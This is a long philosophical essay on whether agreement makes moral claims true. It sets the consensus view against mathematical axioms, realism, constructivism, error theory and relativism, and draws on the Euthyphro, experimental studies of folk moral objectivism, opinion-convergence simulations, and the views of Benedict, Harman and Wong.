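# Does agreement make moral claims true? Consensus, constructivism, error theory and the comparison with mathematics

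## The question and the positions it divides

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean, whether any are true and, if some are, what makes them true. One answer to the last question is that agreement does. On this view, cruelty is wrong because people, or the people who have thought hardest about the matter, agree that it is. A comparison with mathematics gives this view some support. Mathematicians start from axioms, which are basic statements adopted without proof, yet few people conclude that theorems are mere opinion. Perhaps ethics can rest on agreed starting points too.

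If everyone in a society accepted slavery, including the slaves, would their agreement make it permissible? Would it be a reason to think slavery permissible, without making it so? Or would it be neither? Many people in ancient Greece and Rome accepted slavery. The philosopher Catherine Wilson, in *Was it Always True that Slavery was Wrong?*, notes that slaves did most of the work in ancient farming, mining and construction, and that the law let their owners beat them, work them to death or use them for sex. Aristotle thought slavery was natural because he believed some people were suited to intellectual life and others to manual labour. But slavery also had ancient opponents, so the agreement was never complete.

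The constitutive claim is that moral statements are true because the relevant people agree on them, so the agreement would have made slavery permissible. The evidential claim is that agreement indicates a moral truth that does not depend on it, so the agreement would have been evidence that slavery was permissible. Someone who says "we all agree that slavery is wrong" could have either claim in mind, and it can be hard to tell which. The agreement might also have neither made slavery permissible nor been evidence that it was. Wilson traces the ancient acceptance of slavery partly to a picture of natural hierarchy that suited the privileged, and partly to a groundless fear that art and science would die without a leisured class. Beliefs with these causes reflect the interests of the people who hold them and are poor evidence of moral truth.

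The word "makes" needs some care. Melis Erdur, in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Realism* (2016), starts by asking why a particular killing was not wrong. If the answer is that it was self-defence, we can then ask why self-defence matters. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total happiness they produce, will give one reason, and a Kantian, who asks whether everyone could act on the same principle, will give another. Erdur takes "because we judge it so" and "because an independent reality dictates it" to be rival answers at the end of this chain of questions. Erdur thinks both are bad moral answers, because genocide is wrong on account of the suffering and loss in it. Blanchard (2019), in *Melis Erdur's Moral Argument Against Moral Realism*, replies that the last step changes the subject from the reasons that count against genocide to what it is for anything to count as a moral reason.

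Blanchard seems right about that, and the distinction helps defenders of the constitutive claim. They can say that slavery is wrong because of what it does to slaves, and that agreement gives such facts their moral weight. This helps only partly, because the account still implies that if the agreement lapsed, the slaves' suffering would no longer matter morally, even though they would suffer exactly as before.

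### Five positions on the case

Realists cite slavery as something that was wrong through the thousands of years in which most people accepted it, as Erdur notes in a shorter piece, *Both moral realism and relativism are wrong*. Relativists use the same example to warn against moral confidence, because slaveholders were certain that objective truth was on their side.

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true and that their truth does not depend on anyone's attitudes or agreement. For a realist, the slave society's agreement does not make slavery permissible. If slavery is wrong, everyone there is mistaken, just as a whole population could be mistaken about whether diamonds are carbon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* makes this comparison and contrasts a diamond's composition with its price, which really would be higher if everyone thought it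 was. Realists deny that wrongness depends on what people think in the way price does, but they can allow that it depends on minds in other ways, for example on how much the slaves suffer.

Constructivists hold that what agents would accept, agree to or be committed to from a practical standpoint determines which moral claims are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) refers to what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions of choice. The members of the slave society have not agreed under such conditions. Perhaps they would withdraw their agreement if none of them knew who would be master and who slave, a device that John Rawls made famous. If so, a constructivist can call slavery wrong there despite what everyone thinks. Other constructivists start from the individual. *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (Greif, 2025)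 explains that, for Sharon Street, a person's reasons follow from that person's own values. On this view, a slaveholder with certain values may be making no mistake.

Error theorists hold that moral claims aim to state facts but that none is true, because the facts they require do not exist. An atheist takes the same view of claims about God. J. L. Mackie, who coined the name in 1977, thought that moral claims presuppose objective demands on conduct and that the world contains none. So the slave society's belief that slavery is permissible is untrue, however many people share it, and so is an abolitionist's belief that slavery is wrong. An error theorist will accept the sentence "slavery is not wrong", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on anti-realism warns against taking this to suggest, as it would in everyday speech, that slavery is all right, since error theorists also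 hold that nothing is morally permissible.

Relativism is the view that moral claims are true or false only relative to the standards of a group or person. "Slavery is permissible" is true relative to a slave society's standards and false relative to those of a society that condemns slavery, and neither verdict is true independently of any standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) distinguishes two versions, which differ on whether a modern critic can truly say that the slaveholders acted wrongly. Under appraiser relativism, the critic's own standards apply, so the critic can. Under agent relativism, the slaveholders' standards apply, so the critic cannot. Wilson argues that if ancient slavery was not wrong, then people have since learned nothing about the moral acceptability of slavery. That seems plainly false, which counts against agent relativism.

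Non-cognitivists think that moral judgements do not aim at truth. A. J. Ayer held that saying "stealing money is wrong" amounts to saying "stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. On this view, the slave society shares an attitude, and there is no moral fact for its agreement to create or indicate. A non-cognitivist can still oppose slavery as fiercely as anyone. Some, following Simon Blackburn, also try to justify calling moral sentences true.

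### The consensus argument

The comparison with mathematics suggests a quicker way to moral truth:

1. Axioms and rules that mathematicians agree on fix mathematical truth.
2. Ethics has axioms and standards of reasoning that philosophers, or the members of a society, agree on.
3. What suffices for truth in mathematics suffices for truth in ethics.

So there are moral truths, and agreement fixes them.

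This argument has no settled name in the literature, so it is called "the consensus argument" here. A moral axiom, in the sense of premise 2, is a basic moral principle from which people derive others without deriving it from anything else. If a society agrees that no one may own a person, the wrongness of slavery follows by logic, much as a theorem would, because a slave is a person whom someone owns. But a slave society could agree, in Aristotle's spirit, that whoever is fit only for manual labour may be owned by others, and that some people are fit for nothing else. It follows just as validly that enslaving those people is permissible. Logic alone doesn't show which conclusion is true, so the argument depends on whether agreement makes the axioms true.

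Similar arguments appear outside academic philosophy. In 2006 a reader of the website AskPhilosophers proposed treating the wrongness of taking innocent life as a postulate, like the postulates of geometry, which people either accept or do not. The reader did not appeal to agreement, but also hoped to get past the dispute over whether ethics is objective. The philosopher Matthew Silverstein (2006) was unpersuaded, because nobody wants a building by an architect who will adopt just any geometry, and physicists and philosophers argue about which geometry fits actual space. If ethics were modelled on geometry, people would likewise argue about which moral system is correct.

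*Falsifying Ethical Values*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, bears on premise 3. It argues that mathematicians may stipulate axioms because axioms make no statement about reality. If moral axioms could be stipulated in the same way, "genocide is bad" would have no truth value, which the essay treats as absurd. An error theorist would be less quick to call this absurd, at least if the result were only that the sentence is not true. A commenter added that mathematicians are less free than the essay suggests, since they would reject axioms that turned out to contradict one another.

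The consensus argument is valid, provided that "fix" means the same thing throughout. If mathematicians' agreement were only good evidence of which statements are true, the premises would support at most the evidential claim about ethics, and the conclusion would not follow. If agreement is instead what makes statements true, the argument contradicts error theory, because it concludes that some moral claims are true, so an error theorist has to reject a premise. Premise 3 is the natural one to reject, since a person can grant the whole account of mathematics and still think that moral claims require something more of the world than agreed axioms.

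Defenders of the consensus argument disagree with constructivists on a narrower point. Both believe in moral truths that depend on people, but constructivists think these truths depend on an agent's standpoint or an ideal procedure, while defenders of the consensus argument think they depend on a community's agreement. If the consensus argument is sound, constructivists are either wrong about the source of moral truth or have left part of it out.

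In *Answering Moral Skepticism*, Shelly Kagan calls a view constructivist if it reduces moral facts to facts about the attitudes and reactions of the relevant minds. Kagan describes the most common form of relativism as a social version of this view, on which a code binds a society because enough of its members accept it. By this definition the consensus argument is itself constructivist, and with "society" in premise 2 it is close to ordinary relativism plus an analogy with mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes minimal moral realism, which denies only non-cognitivism and error theory, from robust moral realism, which adds that moral facts are objective. The consensus argument could establish only minimal realism.

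Constructivists also face an objection from the opposite side, that agreement should not determine moral truth at all. If it did, people could make anything right by agreeing to it. Erdur argues that if most people approved of slavery, the natural conclusion would be that most people were corrupt, and slavery would still be wrong. This objection is aimed at views that base moral truth on actual judgements, but many constructivists appeal instead to the judgements people would make under favourable conditions. *Review of Moral Realism* (Kawall, 2005) summarises a dilemma that the realist Russ Shafer-Landau raises for them. If the conditions include moral requirements, such as that the judges be honest and benevolent, then some moral standards were in place before the judges made their judgements. If the conditions include no moral requirements, the judges' attitudes seem too arbitrary to be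 the basis of morality. *Can Rawls' Constructivism Avoid the Euthyphro Dilemma?* (Zhou, 2015) argues that Rawls's theory, at least, is not open to Shafer-Landau's criticisms. Either way, the consensus argument is more vulnerable than constructivism, because it relies on a community's actual agreement, which doesn't have to meet any conditions.

### Whose agreement, of what kind, and on what

Premise 2 mentions philosophers and the members of a society, two groups that may disagree with each other. Philosophers are the closer match for mathematicians, who are experts in a subject that most people never study far. In the slavery case, however, expertise is no safeguard, since Aristotle defended slavery. For society as a whole, Kagan compares morality to grammar. The rules of Mexican Spanish hold because a large enough majority of speakers broadly agree on them, even if some disagree and often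 no one can state the rules. This model is attractive, but it leaves open which society counts for a person who is, in Kagan's example, an American, a Hindu and a member of the Mob. It also leaves open what follows when a society lacks sufficient consensus. There might be no moral truth in that case, or everything that the code does not forbid might be permissible.

Agreement can also be either actual, which a real group has reached, or ideal, which people would reach under specified conditions such as full information. The slave society has actual agreement on slavery but may well lack ideal agreement, so appealing to ideal agreement would let a defender of the consensus argument condemn that society. But the agreement among mathematicians in premise 1 is presumably actual. If the argument relies on actual agreement in mathematics and ideal agreement in ethics, the comparison between them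 is weaker, and the conclusion is hard to distinguish from constructivism.

Finally, people can agree on axioms, methods or verdicts. Erdur's utilitarian and Kantian can agree that killing in self-defence is permissible while deriving this from different principles. Two people can share a method, such as testing principles against particular cases, and still reach opposite verdicts. How far a society can be mistaken depends on which kind of agreement fixes moral truth. If agreement on verdicts fixes it, the slave society cannot be mistaken about slavery. But if agreement on axioms fixes it, a society whose axioms include the equal standing of all people could unanimously believe that slavery is permissible and be wrong by its own axioms.

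Premise 2 requires agreement on axioms and standards of reasoning. The most obvious examples of moral agreement, such as that slavery is wrong or that torturing babies for fun is wrong, are agreements on verdicts. They support premise 2 only if they rest on shared axioms.

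## Agreement as evidence and agreement as what makes a claim true

The difference between the evidential and constitutive claims is at least as old as Plato's *Euthyphro*, written in the fourth century BC. Socrates meets Euthyphro, who is prosecuting his own father over the death of a labourer and is sure that this is pious. Socrates asks what piety is. Euthyphro says it is what the gods love, but the Greek gods quarrel, so an act one god loves and another hates would be both pious and impious. Euthyphro then says the pious is what all the gods love. This is a consensus theory of piety, with the gods as the group.

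Socrates asks whether the gods love the pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Euthyphro chooses the first answer, which undermines his definition of the pious as what all the gods love. If the gods love an act because it is pious, something other than their love must make it pious. Their unanimous love could still be a perfect sign of piety, if they love every pious act and no others.

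If Euthyphro had answered that acts are pious because the gods love them, the gods could not have loved those acts for being pious. People who hold the constitutive claim about morality likewise accept that, before people agree, there is no moral truth to guide them, although they may have other reasons for agreeing, such as sympathy or fear.

The philosopher Crispin Wright restated the question without the gods in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992). He considers "best opinion", which is what a suitable judge would think in ideal conditions for judging the matter. Suppose that best opinion on some subject is always true. It might track the truth, meaning that good judges detect facts that don't depend on their opinions. Or it might determine the truth, meaning that the facts consist only in what good judges would say. Wright thought that best opinion plausibly determines colour but only tracks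 shape.

Wright tells these apart by starting from a formula: if conditions C hold, then p is true if and only if a suitable judge would judge that p. For best opinion to determine the truth, people must be able to know the formula by reflection alone, without checking the judges' record. They must also be able to specify C informatively, not just as "whatever it takes to get the answer right". Whether C holds must not depend on the kind of facts the judge is assessing. And there must be no better explanation of why opinion and truth match. Colour meets these requirements fairly well, since C can be normal eyesight and daylight, and neither depends on which things are red. In an earlier paper, Wright argued that morality fails the independence requirement, because a suitable judge of moral questions has to be morally decent, and who counts as decent is itself a moral question. Shafer-Landau's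 dilemma for constructivists rests on the same difficulty.

Wright's question is about ideal judges, whereas the consensus argument relies on the agreement of people as they are.

### Four tests

Four questions help to show which kind of agreement is at work in a given case:

1. Explanation: does the truth of the claim explain why the group agrees, or does the agreement explain why the claim is true?
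2. Error: could the whole group be wrong?
3. Counterfactual: what would be true if the group had agreed otherwise?
4. Dissent: what is a lone dissenter asserting?

Money is the easiest case of agreement making a claim true. Dollar bills are money because people accept them as money. One person can be wrong about one bill, which may be counterfeit, but the people who use dollars can't all be wrong that dollars are money. If nobody had ever accepted them, they would be just printed paper. Someone who insists that dollars are not money is either mistaken or urging other people to stop using them.

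The same answers apply to a rule of chess. A bishop may cross the board diagonally in one move because players agreed that it may. In the medieval game, the bishop's predecessor jumped exactly two squares, so the claim that it could cross the board in one move was false until players changed the rule in the late fifteenth century. Everyone in a village chess club could misremember the rules, but only because a wider group sets them. A player who moves a bishop like a knight and calls the move legal has not discovered something that everyone else missed.

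The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old whether or not anyone agrees that it is. Geologists agree on the figure because of what they have measured in rocks and meteorites. In 1897 the physicist Lord Kelvin put the age at between 20 and 40 million years, and many physicists wrongly accepted this. If everyone had gone on accepting his estimate, it would still have been false. A lone dissenter could be right, because the claim is about the planet. *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism* (Pölzler and Wright, 2019) gives the everyday example of a rectangular computer screen, which would still be rectangular if we all believed that it was round.

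Colour is a harder case. Under orange street lights, a whole crowd can be wrong about the colour of a car. But if everyone with normal eyesight keeps seeing a tomato as red in daylight, it is hard to say how they could be mistaken, unless colour is a physical property of surfaces that their appearance might fail to reveal. The explanation test is just as hard to apply, because people see red because of the tomato's surface, but that kind of surface may count as red only because of how it looks to people. A dissenter probably has unusual eyesight. If human eyes had evolved so that tomatoes looked grey to everyone, some philosophers would say that tomatoes would have been grey. Others would say that they would still have been red, because "red" refers to how things look to people as they actually are. On this second view, colours can depend on human responses even though different responses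 would not have changed them, so the counterfactual test can fail to detect dependence. Colour also depends on how people see, not on whether they agree, so it is a poor model for the constitutive claim even if Wright's account of it is correct.

For "torture for fun is wrong", most of the natural answers match those for the age of the Earth. People explain why it is wrong by pointing to the victim's agony, not to a consensus. A defender of the constitutive claim can reply, as with slavery, that agreement gives such facts their moral weight, but the error test is harder to answer. If everyone came to enjoy torture as public entertainment, it seems natural to say that they would all be wrong, as many people now say of societies that accepted slavery.

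The counterfactual test gives a similar result, but a defender can avoid it with a reply borrowed from accounts of colour. On this reply, "wrong" refers to what we actually agree to condemn, so torture would still be wrong even if we had all come to like it. But the members of a torture-loving society could define "wrong" by their own actual agreement and conclude that torture is fine, and the constitutive claim gives no reason to prefer our definition to theirs.

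The one person in the torture-loving society who objects to the shows seems to be saying something true that the others have missed. But the constitutive claim implies that the objection is false and will become true if enough people come to believe it.

A relativist will say that these answers only apply our own standards to the torture-loving society. An error theorist can accept all the answers and still deny that torture is wrong, because the four tests show what kind of fact moral claims seem to be about, not whether there are any such facts. Claims about witches are similar. A whole village could be mistaken about who is a witch, and its agreement would not make anyone a witch, yet there are no witches.

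### Why a group that is never wrong need not make anything true

If geologists could never agree on a false age for the Earth, their agreement would match the fact in every possible case. But it would not make the Earth that age, because the Earth formed long before there were any geologists. In general, if a group can't be wrong about p, then p is true if and only if the group agrees that p, provided that the group has a view. Since this relation is symmetric, it leaves open whether p is true because the group agrees or the group agrees because p is true.

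If a group's agreement makes a claim true, the group cannot be wrong about that claim. The converse does not follow, because a group might never be wrong even though something other than its agreement makes its claims true. The consensus argument makes it easy to miss this. Even if mathematicians had never agreed on a false theorem, this would not show that their agreement makes theorems true.

The evidential claim and the constitutive claim also cannot both be the basic account of the same agreement. Suppose that cruelty is wrong because people agree that it is, and that they agree because they noticed that it is wrong. Then they had to notice that cruelty was wrong before they agreed, but it was not wrong until they agreed. The two claims are compatible only when they concern different agreements. For example, a tourist who asks three shopkeepers whether they take euros is using their agreement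 as evidence of the much larger agreement that makes euros money there.

Agreement is stronger evidence when people reach it independently, but it can make a claim true even when they don't. If ten witnesses copied their story from one person, their agreement is about as much evidence as one witness's account. But if ten million people accept a currency only because other people do, it is still money. So anyone who defends a moral consensus by pointing out that people reached it independently is treating the consensus as evidence.

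### How people treat agreement in experiments

Psychologists have studied for about two decades whether people without philosophical training think moral claims are objective. Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, gave 50 Princeton undergraduates 26 statements about facts, ethics, social conventions and taste. The students rated how far they agreed with each statement and said whether it was true, false or an opinion. They then learned that another person disagreed with them about some of the statements, and said whether that person was surely mistaken or whether it was possible that neither of them was. A statement scored 3, the maximum for objectivity, if a student called it true or false and thought the other person surely mistaken, and 1 if the student called it an opinion and thought that neither need be mistaken.

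Facts scored 2.91 on average, ethical statements 2.56, conventions 2.00 and taste 1.34. A second experiment, with 76 people, replaced the true-or-opinion question with one about whether there could be a correct answer. Facts then scored 2.70 and ethical statements 2.60, a difference too small to be reliable.

The answers behind these averages varied widely from issue to issue. In the first experiment, 68 per cent of the students called it true that opening fire on a crowd is bad, but only 2 per cent called it true that abortion is permissible in the case described, although they tended to agree that it was permissible. In the second, 83 per cent thought there could be a correct answer about robbing a bank to pay for a holiday, and 22 per cent thought so about abortion. Nearly everyone condemns bank robbery, which suggests that perceived agreement might be affecting the answers.

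Goodwin and Darley followed this up in 2012 in *Why are some moral beliefs perceived to be more objective than others*. The more consensus people believed there was about a moral claim, the more objective they took it to be, even after the researchers controlled for how strongly people agreed with the claim themselves. The researchers also changed how much consensus participants believed there was, and judgements of objectivity rose with perceived consensus, so the link is causal.

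Children aged four to six, like adults, are more likely to say that only one side of a moral disagreement can be right when it concerns a widely shared belief than when it concerns a controversial one. Heiphetz and Young (2016), in *Can only one person be right?*, told 84 children and 49 adults about two characters who disagreed, and asked whether only one of them could be right or both could. Some disagreements concerned widely shared beliefs, such as whether it is better to share with someone or to pull their hair. Others concerned controversial ones, such as whether it is worse to stomp on someone's foot or to hit them. The difference between responses to widely shared beliefs and to controversial beliefs about harmful acts was 1.34 standard deviations for adults and 0.81 for children. A second study, with 137 children and 119 adults, found the same pattern.

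It is less clear that consensus was the cause here. Heiphetz and Young had chosen the controversial pairs because other adults rated the two acts as equally good or equally bad. A participant who thinks stomping and hitting are about equally bad may say "both can be right" because neither act is clearly worse, without being a relativist. A third study used different material, including whether it is all right to mock a poor classmate or to tell small, kind lies, and again found more "only one" answers for the widely shared beliefs. That makes the worry less serious, though it is still harder to judge whether a kind lie is wrong than whether mockery is.

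Ayars and Nichols (2020), in *Rational learners and metaethics*, argue that it is reasonable to treat near-unanimity as some evidence that a question has a single correct answer. People who are at all good at finding the correct answer should tend to converge if it is the same for everyone, and to scatter if it varies from one person or culture to another. In the paper's experiments, people were more likely to treat a moral claim as universally true when told that a vast majority agreed about it than when told that a bare majority did.

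Ayars and Nichols also found that participants who gave up universal truth still regarded very unusual positions as mistaken. This can make sense. For example, if 49 per cent of people say that it is summer, 49 per cent say winter and 2 per cent say autumn, the two large groups are probably in different hemispheres, and the 2 per cent are probably wrong.

### Do people hold the evidential or the constitutive claim?

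Ayars and Nichols describe their participants as using agreement as evidence about whether a question has one answer, not about what the answer is. The results also fit the constitutive claim better than they may seem to, because someone who thought that agreement makes moral claims true would expect one answer where everybody agrees and several where groups differ. The usual question about disagreement, whether someone must be mistaken, cannot distinguish the two readings. A lone dissenter is mistaken both about the age of the Earth, where agreement is only evidence, and about whether dollars are money, where agreement makes the claim true.

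On average, 55 per cent of Goodwin and Darley's first group called a statement about convention true, against 37 per cent for an ethical statement. For one convention statement, about driving on the left, the figure was 86 per cent. Traffic rules hold because people adopted them, so calling a statement true does not show that a person thinks it is independent of agreement.

Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, put the counterfactual test to people directly. They first taught participants the difference between making a moral judgement and describing the nature of morality, then asked them to choose among several descriptions. According to one, a wrong action would still be wrong if most people in one's culture thought otherwise. According to another, it would not be wrong if most of them did not believe it was. According to a third, an action is wrong only if God forbids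 it, which is the answer Euthyphro did not choose.

Most participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. Many thought that moral truth depends both on their own beliefs and on the dominant beliefs in their culture. In their review of the field, Pölzler and Wright report that 87 per cent of responses to general questions about morality, and 92 per cent of responses about particular moral statements, went against objectivism. These figures suggest that some people hold something like the constitutive claim, but they don't measure support for it, because they include answers on which moral truth depends on God or on the individual, or does not exist. One task in the survey used a comparison with mathematics to represent realism and a comparison with social conventions to represent dependence on culture. Neither option fitted the consensus argument, which treats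 mathematics as a product of agreement.

Other results suggest that people think moral truth is independent of agreement. An earlier study by Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues had found people readier to say that both sides are right when one side belongs to a remote tribe or an alien species. That looks like a belief that each group's agreement fixes its own moral truths. In *Folk Moral Objectivism* (2021), Sousa, Allard and colleagues reply that participants may have assumed that the exotic people misunderstood the act in question. They argue that when harm seems unjust, people generally think that only the party who condemns it is correct. Different questions evidently bring out different views, and many people may have no settled view. Pölzler and Wright also warn that participants may be answering a different question from the intended one, such as how much consensus there is on the issue.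 If so, part of the link between consensus and objectivity comes from a misunderstanding.

Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025), in *Signaling (in)tolerance*, doubt that people are drawing inferences from consensus. They point out that it is odd for the number of people who agree to affect whether a claim is objective or relative. Even a relativist who thinks murder is wrong because people agree it is need not think the claim becomes less relative as more people agree. Their explanation is social. When a person calls a moral claim objective, others take this as a sign that the person won't tolerate disagreement about it. Showing this intolerance carries little risk when nearly everyone agrees, and it reassures allies.

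In the first of their five studies, 210 Americans read a survey answer from someone called John. For half of them, John said that a moral disagreement has at most one correct answer, and for the other half, he said that each side can be correct by its own standards. Participants rated the relativist John as more tolerant, more empathic, better in character and more desirable as a friend or colleague. In the second study, objectivists came across as taking morality more seriously. In the fourth, participants gave different answers about objectivity depending on whether they were trying to impress someone who agreed with them or someone who disagreed. In the fifth, participants were told only that such a person would evaluate them, and this had no effect on their answers. So there is good evidence that people judge objectivists and relativists differently, but much weaker evidence that this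 explains what people say about objectivity when nobody has asked them to make an impression. Rose and Nichols, in *From Punishment to Universalism*, offer another explanation, that the wish to punish wrongdoers leads people to regard a moral claim as universal.

### How a belief in one right answer can produce agreement

People who treat consensus as a sign that there is a single truth may also change their minds to match it, which makes the consensus larger. Sytsma, Muldoon and Nichols (2021), in *The Meta-Wisdom of Crowds*, simulated this with 1,000 artificial agents. Each agent starts by accepting or rejecting some claim, and is either a universalist, who thinks there is a single truth about the claim, or a relativist. Agents repeatedly sample one another's opinions. A universalist switches sides if at least 70 per cent in the sample hold the opposite view, and becomes a relativist if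 neither side reaches 55 per cent. A relativist ignores the majority unless it reaches 95 per cent, and then becomes a universalist.

When all the agents began as universalists, they quickly became unanimous unless opinion was almost evenly split at the start. Agents who all began as relativists became unanimous only if fewer than about 32 per cent or more than about 64 per cent of them initially accepted the claim. Lowering the 95 per cent threshold to 94 and the 55 per cent threshold to 53 was enough to make universalists unanimous even from an even split.

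Nothing in this model makes the claim true or false, yet the agents behave as if there were a fact to find and reach complete agreement. This is a serious problem for treating agreement as evidence wherever people form moral opinions in a similar way. Becklloyd and Sytsma (2019), in *Simulating Metaethics*, raise this problem for Nichols's defence of inference from consensus. That inference is sound only if people's opinions are largely independent, and opinions stop being independent when people make the inference and adjust their own views to fit.

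Gustafsson and Peterson (2010), in *A computer simulation of the argument from disagreement*, built a model that contains moral facts. They found that if the facts influenced opinion even slightly, consensus soon followed, despite false authorities and random disturbances. *Do Computer Simulations Support the Argument from Disagreement?* (2012) replies that this result is much weaker in a different model of how opinions spread. Consensus can arise in simulations with or without moral facts, so we need to know how a consensus came about before drawing conclusions from it.

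Sytsma and colleagues mainly studied whether believing in one right answer is useful. This belief helps when people only need to do the same thing, such as settle on a greeting, but it can also entrench unfairness. In one simulation, musicians and sculptors both gain by spending the evening together, but the musicians prefer a concert and the sculptors a gallery. Universalists, who believe there is one right answer, settle on one venue sooner, which raises the total benefit but leaves one group permanently worse off. The agreement is real and useful, but the losing group could reasonably ask why it should count as correct.

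### What the experiments can show about moral truth

Some realists argue that morality seems objective to ordinary people, and that we should presume things are as they seem until we have reason to think otherwise. Pölzler and Wright suggest that, if their survey is right, this presumption may favour the realists' opponents. The presumption is weak whichever side it favours, because people can be wrong about the nature of things they deal with every day. If everyone believed that banknotes had value because of some property of the paper, the value would still come from acceptance. And a survey in which everyone was an objectivist would fit an error theory like Mackie's as well as it would fit realism.

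The experiments are better evidence of what people mean when they appeal to agreement than of what makes moral claims true. Someone who says "everyone knows that's wrong" may be citing evidence, reporting a convention or warning others not to argue. Even if surveys showed that nearly everyone thinks agreement makes moral claims true, counting that as proof would assume that agreement settles such questions.

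## Agreement in an actual group: society or experts

The American anthropologist Ruth Benedict applied the constitutive claim to whole societies in "Anthropology and the Abnormal" (1934). She wrote that morality is a convenient term for "socially approved habits". People would rather call an act morally good than habitual, but she thought the two descriptions were historically synonymous.

One of Benedict's examples comes from the Kwakiutl of the Pacific Northwest, who treated a death in the family as an insult that the mourners had to wipe out by making someone else mourn. When a chief's sister and her daughter travelled to Victoria and never came back, the chief sent out a war party. It found seven men and two children asleep and killed them, though nobody thought they had played any part in the two earlier deaths. The warriors felt good that evening. Benedict remarks that anyone who felt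 good after such a raid would be abnormal in her own society, while on the Northwest Coast the misfit was the genial person who disliked humiliating a neighbour.

The group that agrees here is a whole society, or at least the large majority who grow up to fit their culture. They share habits, which Benedict thought societies select about as unconsciously as they select the sounds of their language. On this view, a moral claim is true if it matches what the society approves, so the raid was right among the Kwakiutl and would have been wrong in New York.

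Most people in a society may tell lies that they also disapprove of, so approval rather than habit has to be what matters. But J. David Velleman points out in *Foundations for Moral Relativism* (2013) that a community's mores and morality are as different as facts and values, which is a difficulty for relativists. An ethnographer can record that the Kwakiutl approved of the raid without thinking that anyone had a reason to join it.

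Benedict hoped that a society might one day examine its own norms critically and deal with them rationally. She also thought that a small core of right and wrong might be common to all humanity. But it is hard to see how a society could criticize its norms under her definition, because if "good" means "approved here", all of its approved habits are good.

### Harman: an agreement in intentions

Gilbert Harman offered a more careful theory in "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975). He holds that an agreement exists when each member of a group intends to follow a plan or set of principles, on the understanding that the others intend the same. Nobody has to sign anything or remember joining, and the agreement lasts as long as the intentions do. Because intending to do something already involves a motive to do it, the people who agree have a motive to comply, which partly closes Velleman's gap.

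Harman compares "wrong" with "large". A dog can be large for a chihuahua without being large for a dog, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is large, full stop. Similarly, an act can be wrong in relation to one agreement but not another. Harman writes a moral "ought" as a relation with four terms, Ought(A, D, C, M). This means roughly that the best reasons support agent A's doing D, given A's motivating attitudes M and considerations C. In ordinary talk, speakers leave M unstated because they assume that the agent and the audience share it. Harman hypothesizes that M consists of intentions to keep an agreement.

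The theory covers only judgements that someone ought or ought not to have done something, or was right or wrong to do it, which Harman calls inner judgements. Suppose that a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, raised to despise everyone outside the "family", sets out to kill a bank manager. Our moral objections give the killer no reason to stop. Harman concludes that we would misuse language if we said it was wrong of the killer to do this, though we can call the killer a criminal and the killing a terrible thing. For the same reason, Harman thinks it sounds too weak to say that it was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews, and that we say instead that Hitler was evil.

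Many readers will find this hard to accept. It depends on Harman's assumption, which he states but does not defend, that reasons for acting come from a person's goals, desires or intentions. Kantians think that reason itself can give people reasons to act. If Kantians are right, the killer has a reason to spare Ortcutt whatever the killer wants.

Harman's main evidence for an agreement is that people think avoiding harm matters much more than helping. Most people think, for example, that a doctor must not cut up one patient to save five others with the organs, even though the doctor has a duty to help as many patients as possible. This difference would be hard to explain if morality came from sympathy alone, but bargaining offers an explanation. Rich and poor, strong and weak all gain if everyone avoids harming others. Under a strong duty of mutual aid, however, the rich and strong would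 have to give a great deal and would get little back, so they would hold out for a weaker one. The compromise is a strict rule against harm and a looser duty to help, which is roughly what people believe.

Harman's explanation depends on assumptions about the bargainers. Rich people who cared about the poor might accept a strong duty of aid, and strong people with little to fear might refuse a strict rule against harm. Real bargainers also already have moral convictions, which an account of where morality comes from can't take for granted. Harman doesn't claim to have proved the hypothesis, and says that explaining the difference between harm and help is not the same as endorsing it.

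On Harman's theory, the parties to an agreement are the people with matching intentions. They agree on what to do, but need not agree on any moral judgement. An inner judgement is true if it follows from their shared intentions and the facts, so a whole group can be wrong about what its agreement requires. The theory therefore resembles the version of the consensus argument on which people agree on axioms and can still get the theorems wrong. But it establishes less than the consensus argument needs. The theory doesn't cover "Slavery is unjust", because that judges an institution, and Harman neither asserts nor denies that some moralities are objectively better than others.

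### Wong: limits on what a group can make true

David Wong accepts that there is more than one true morality but denies that every existing morality is true. Christopher Gowans, reviewing Wong's *Natural Moralities* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews (2007), explains that for Wong a morality serves both to sustain social cooperation and to help individuals flourish, and that human nature limits how it can do so. People are partly selfish, for instance, so any adequate morality needs a norm of reciprocity, which requires people to return good for good. Children need close care to grow into capable agents, so an adequate morality must also support relationships like those in families.

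Many moralities could satisfy these limits. Wong (2023), in *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, compares traditions that prioritize relationships and community with those that prioritize personal autonomy and rights, and concludes that there is a "bounded plurality" of true moralities. Within the limits, a group's accepted norms determine which values take priority. A member's moral claim is true if it fits those norms and the norms respect the limits.

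A universalist can reply that one morality may require different things in different circumstances, so different customs needn't mean different moral truths. Wong answers that groups differ not only in their circumstances but also in how they rank the same values. Gowans also questions Wong's limits, pointing out that Mahayana Buddhists believe everyone can completely overcome self-interest through training and meditation. If they are right, a norm of reciprocity is less necessary than Wong thinks.

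Slavery probably would not pass Wong's limits, since slaves get so little in return for their work, although that depends on counting them among the people whose cooperation and flourishing matter. If it fails, a slave society's unanimous agreement does not make it permissible. But agreement does not make the limits themselves true, so Wong's version avoids the worst results of the constitutive claim by leaving less for agreement to decide.

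### A century of abolition

Suppose that everyone in a country, including the slaves, supports slavery at the start of a century, and that support then falls by one percentage point a year until nobody supports it. Suppose also that slavery is permissible there whenever most people support it and wrong whenever most people oppose it.

If the constitutive claim is true, the first abolitionist says something false, just as the lone objector in the torture-loving society does, no matter how much the abolitionist knows about the lives of slaves. An abolitionist who believed the claim could learn from an opinion poll that the objection was mistaken. The same goes for every reformer who starts in a minority and later wins over the majority.

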